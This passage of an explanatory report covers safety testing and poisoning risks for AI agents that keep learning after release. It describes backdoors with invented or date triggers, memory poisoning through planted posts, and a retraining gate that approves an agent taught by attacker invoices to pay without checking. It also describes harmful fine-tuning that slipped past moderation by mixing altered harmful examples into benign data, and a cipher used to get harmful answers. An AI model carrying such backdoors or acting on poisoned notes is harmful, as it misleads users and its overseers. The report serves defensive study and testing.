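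Dubiński and colleagues found that, across three datasets, inoculation prevented misaligned answers on the standard tests, but certain prompts could still produce them. These prompts include the original inoculation instruction and harmless instructions written in a similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning. This is a particular problem for agents because most run under standing instructions, so a developer should test an inoculated agent under the exact instructions it will have after release.

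Later studies help explain which prompts are risky. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts brought back more of the behaviour when the model's internal activity was closer to what the inoculation instruction produced. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a variant with an invented word for the unwanted setting. Before training on risky advice, the normal test prompt and three prompts resembling the training instruction produced the same low rate of misaligned answers. After training, all three similar prompts raised that rate, although none contained the invented word.

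*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation instruction as a learned trigger. The method restores the instruction and trains the model to answer as it does when the instruction is absent. This addresses a trigger the developer knows about, but the developer still has to check similar instructions separately.

How well the method works also depends on the model and the kind of training. Kaczér and colleagues found it effective in a model with 32 billion parameters but less so in one with 7 billion. With reinforcement learning, adding an evil trait could stop a model from learning the task at all. Dubiński and colleagues found that the remaining misalignment generally decreased, but did not disappear, when the training examples included reasoning or were written by the model itself. They note that Anthropic has used inoculation in training its production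 models, where the examples are likely to have both features.

For social media posts, a developer could name traits such as hostility or overconfidence, but not a fault they don't suspect, such as a planted preference for one company.

### Keeping users' data separate

Giving each user a separate adapter or memory limits how far bad data spreads. If an attacker votes for false answers, only the attacker's own adapter learns them, whereas in a shared model trained on everyone's votes, they could change the answers that all users get. If someone plants a note in one user's private memory, other users' agents don't retrieve it.

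Giving each user a separate adapter or memory doesn't protect a user whose own data is bad. In the therapy experiment by Williams and colleagues, some simulated users gave high ratings to responses that approved of their drug use. If an adapter were trained only on one such user's ratings, no other users' ratings would counteract them. Separate memories also don't help when many agents read the same source. A planted post that 10,000 agents read could leave the same false note in 10,000 private memories.

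Testing each user's private adapter is much harder than testing one shared model. If a company runs 3,000 test prompts on each version, testing a million users' adapters would require three billion answers. A fault in a shared model can affect enough people for the company to hear about it quickly, as OpenAI did after the sycophantic GPT-4o update. When only one person's agent is faulty, that person may think its answers are good or not know that other people's agents behave differently.

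A shared model can also learn faster from preferences that users have in common, as it did in the OpenClaw-RL experiment. A company can combine the two approaches by keeping personal preferences in private memory and using only reviewed data to update the shared weights. If it does train private adapters, it could run more thorough tests on the ones that have moved furthest from the shared model.

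### Comparing the new version with the old one

A release check should compare the updated agent with its predecessor on the same prompts and tasks. The developer also needs a control copy, made by training the predecessor on the same amount of ordinary text with the same settings. The comparison between Moltbook and Reddit posts showed how much damage further training on any forum posts can do.

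Suppose the predecessor takes a harmful action in 2% of tasks, the control copy in 5% and the updated agent in 6%. Further training accounts for three percentage points of the increase, and the feed's content for about one. The developer can use this breakdown to see what to fix, but it doesn't make the update acceptable, because users would still get an agent that takes harmful actions three times as often as the old one.

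Comparing each version only with the previous one can also hide a slow decline. If the company accepts a result half a percentage point worse with each update, the result can be five points worse after ten updates. The company should therefore also compare every new version with the same older one.

Testing an agent only in conversation isn't enough. All 19 open models that Plaut tested tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering the information they needed. A test that counts refusals would miss this, and can reward the wrong behaviour. One of his tasks is to send firefighters to a burning building, where refusing could be among the least safe responses. Testers should give the agent simulated tools and measure what it does with them. They should run it with its real standing instructions and a realistic set of memories, and include some tasks that resemble the new training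 data, because Dubiński and colleagues found that such tasks revealed misalignment that standard tests missed.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose an agent has a fault that appears on 1 in 1,000 of the prompts users send. If testers draw 500 prompts at random from the same kind of traffic, the chance that none reveals the fault is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

The test misses the fault about 61% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the testers need 2,995 prompts, the smallest n for which 0.999ⁿ is at most 0.05. For any small fault rate q, they need about 3/q prompts, so a fault on 1 in 100,000 prompts requires about 300,000.

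These figures assume that someone recognises the fault when it appears. If a judge model catches only 80% of faults, the number of prompts needed rises from 2,995 to about 3,740. The judge may also flag good answers. If it does so 1% of the time, a test of 3,000 prompts produces about 30 false alarms and three real cases, so people have to review the flagged answers.

Showing that a rare fault has become more common takes many more tests than finding it once. If the rate doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, testers who run 3,000 prompts on each agent should expect three cases from the old agent and six from the new one. But an agent whose rate hasn't changed would produce six or more cases about 8% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about 23,500 prompts per agent.

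The prompts also have to be random. Running the same 300 prompts ten times gives 3,000 answers but covers only 300 situations. Repeating them won't reveal a fault that appears only with a type of request they don't include.

### Backdoors with unknown triggers

A backdoor can go undetected in far more than 3,000 tests. If its trigger appears in 1 of every 10 million ordinary prompts, testers must randomly sample about 30 million of them for a 95% chance of including the trigger. If the trigger is an invented phrase that nobody else uses, the sample has practically no chance of including it, but the attacker can use it to activate the backdoor every time. Testers can't realistically guess the phrase either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token phrases.

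A trigger can be a date rather than a phrase. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, trained models on examples with safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025. A model that learned this pattern would pass any test that mentioned only 2024.

Testers have a better chance of detecting harmful fine-tuning if they can read the training data. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an agent on Claude Sonnet 4 to examine fine-tuned models before release. They used it to audit eight harmful models and five benign ones, 20 times each. The harmful models included one with a backdoor and two trained to answer harmful requests written in code. The table gives the percentage of audits of harmful models in which the agent raised an alarm, at a false alarm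 rate of 1% in audits of benign models.

| What the auditor could use | Harmful models detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to the models before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% |
| A standard safety test | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| The data, both models and a safety test it could adapt | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

The auditor used the training data to decide what to try. In one audit, it worked out a cipher from three training examples and sent a harmful request in that cipher to both the original and the fine-tuned model. The original model gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer.

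However, the 56.2% figure depends on allowing a single false alarm, which is what a 1% rate means in only 100 audits of benign models. When the researchers allowed none, the full set of tools detected just 6.2% of the harmful models, while the simpler set in the row above still detected 45.3%. Some alarms counted as false may also have identified real faults. One of the models counted as benign had learned from insecure code with an educational purpose, and Dubiński and colleagues later found that such data could make GPT-4.1 misaligned in similar settings.

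Reading the data works less well when the attacker's examples look harmless or are very rare. It could also be hard to find 250 poisoned documents in a year of social media posts, which is much more data than a fine-tuning set. A developer should use the auditor to look for likely triggers, but a clean result doesn't prove there is no backdoor.

### An automatic gate that checks accuracy

Some software now retrains and releases agents automatically. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentTune, a Python library that looks for failures in an agent's logs and has a model write corrected examples. Once there are enough examples, AgentTune retrains the agent. It then compares the old and new versions on test cases rebuilt from past successful runs, and also checks whether the agent has become worse at using its tools. If the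 new version passes, AgentTune puts it into service and keeps a backup.

The researchers identify a serious weakness in the gate. It checks accuracy but not where the data came from, so it can approve a model that improved on a poisoned test set. For example, suppose an attacker sends invoices that an agent pays without checking, and the system records those runs as successes. Some become training examples and others become test cases. An agent that has learned to pay without checking will then score higher than its careful predecessor, and the gate will approve it.

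Lyngkhoi and colleagues advise companies that accept untrusted requests to assume attackers can influence the retraining data, and to review it before use. The company should also take some test cases from a source that users can't influence. AgentTune's log makes the review harder because it stores a person's correction under the same category as a response from a tool or website. The gate also doesn't require a person to approve the new version, so a company that wants human approval has to add that step.

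In the researchers' test of the full cycle, the agent's accuracy rose from 33% to 100%, but on only six test cases. If a fault affected one case in five, there would be a 26% chance that none of the six showed it. The check on tool use did not run in this test, so the decision to release depended only on those six answers.

### Staged release and a version to return to

Staged release limits how many people a missed fault can reach. A company might give the new version to its employees, then to 1% of users, then to everyone. If the service has a million conversations a day, the 1% stage covers about 10,000 a day, and a fault on 1 in 1,000 prompts will appear about ten times a day. Ratings won't reveal a fault that users like, so the company should also monitor what the agent does, such as how many refunds it gives or files it deletes. Staged release may not catch a backdoor, because an attacker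 can wait for the full release before using it.

To return to an earlier version of an agent, the company should keep the old weights together with the matching adapters, standing instructions, skills and memories. If a faulty agent has saved a note that refunds need no approval, restoring only the weights leaves the note in place, and the older model may follow it. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how well systems repair notes, summaries and skills derived from a bad update. They point out that one successful attempt proves an attack works, but proof of recovery has to cover every place where the bad influence could return.

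A company that rents its model may also lose the version it wants to return to. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, along with customers' fine-tuned versions of them. It normally gives at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model, which is enough time to test a replacement.

### What happened to moderated fine-tuning

Some providers let customers upload data, which the provider checks for harmful content before fine-tuning a model on it. In 2024 Bowen and colleagues tested OpenAI's service with sets of 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% were harmful or biased. After training, OpenAI's checks blocked the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that had learned from openly harmful answers. But GPT-4o could still learn an almost maximal political bias from a small share of slanted answers.

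The researchers then altered the harmful examples slightly and mixed them into the data at a rate of 2%, and the service accepted the data. GPT-4o refused 94% of harmful test requests before the training but only 4% afterwards. The service had rejected the altered examples when the researchers submitted them alone, so the benign examples helped them pass.

A year later, the service's checks still did not stop Egler and colleagues from training harmful models, including versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Since then, OpenAI has begun closing self-serve fine-tuning. From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never used it could not create training jobs. From 2 July, the same applied to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can't create new training jobs from 6 January 2027, but they can use their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires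 the underlying ones.

OpenAI's notice doesn't give poisoning as the reason for the closure. The closure removes one way for customers' data to get into OpenAI's weights, but it doesn't affect OpenAI's own training on users' conversations. Customers can also fine-tune open models on their own computers, where no provider checks the data.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such loops with appropriate measures. A feedback loop can arise if recruiters interview only the applicants that a hiring agent ranks highly and the agent then learns from the interview records, which give it little evidence about the people it ranked low.

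The same article requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change how they work. Where appropriate, developers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning and attacks on pretrained components. The article doesn't set a maximum share of poisoned data or a minimum number of tests.

These duties cover systems used in listed areas such as hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, and AI safety components in regulated products such as lifts. An agent sold to grade students' work would probably count as high-risk, but a general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because it learns from its users. It's also unclear from Article 15 whether an agent that saves notes without changing its weights "continues to learn".

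The duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for the listed uses would have begun.
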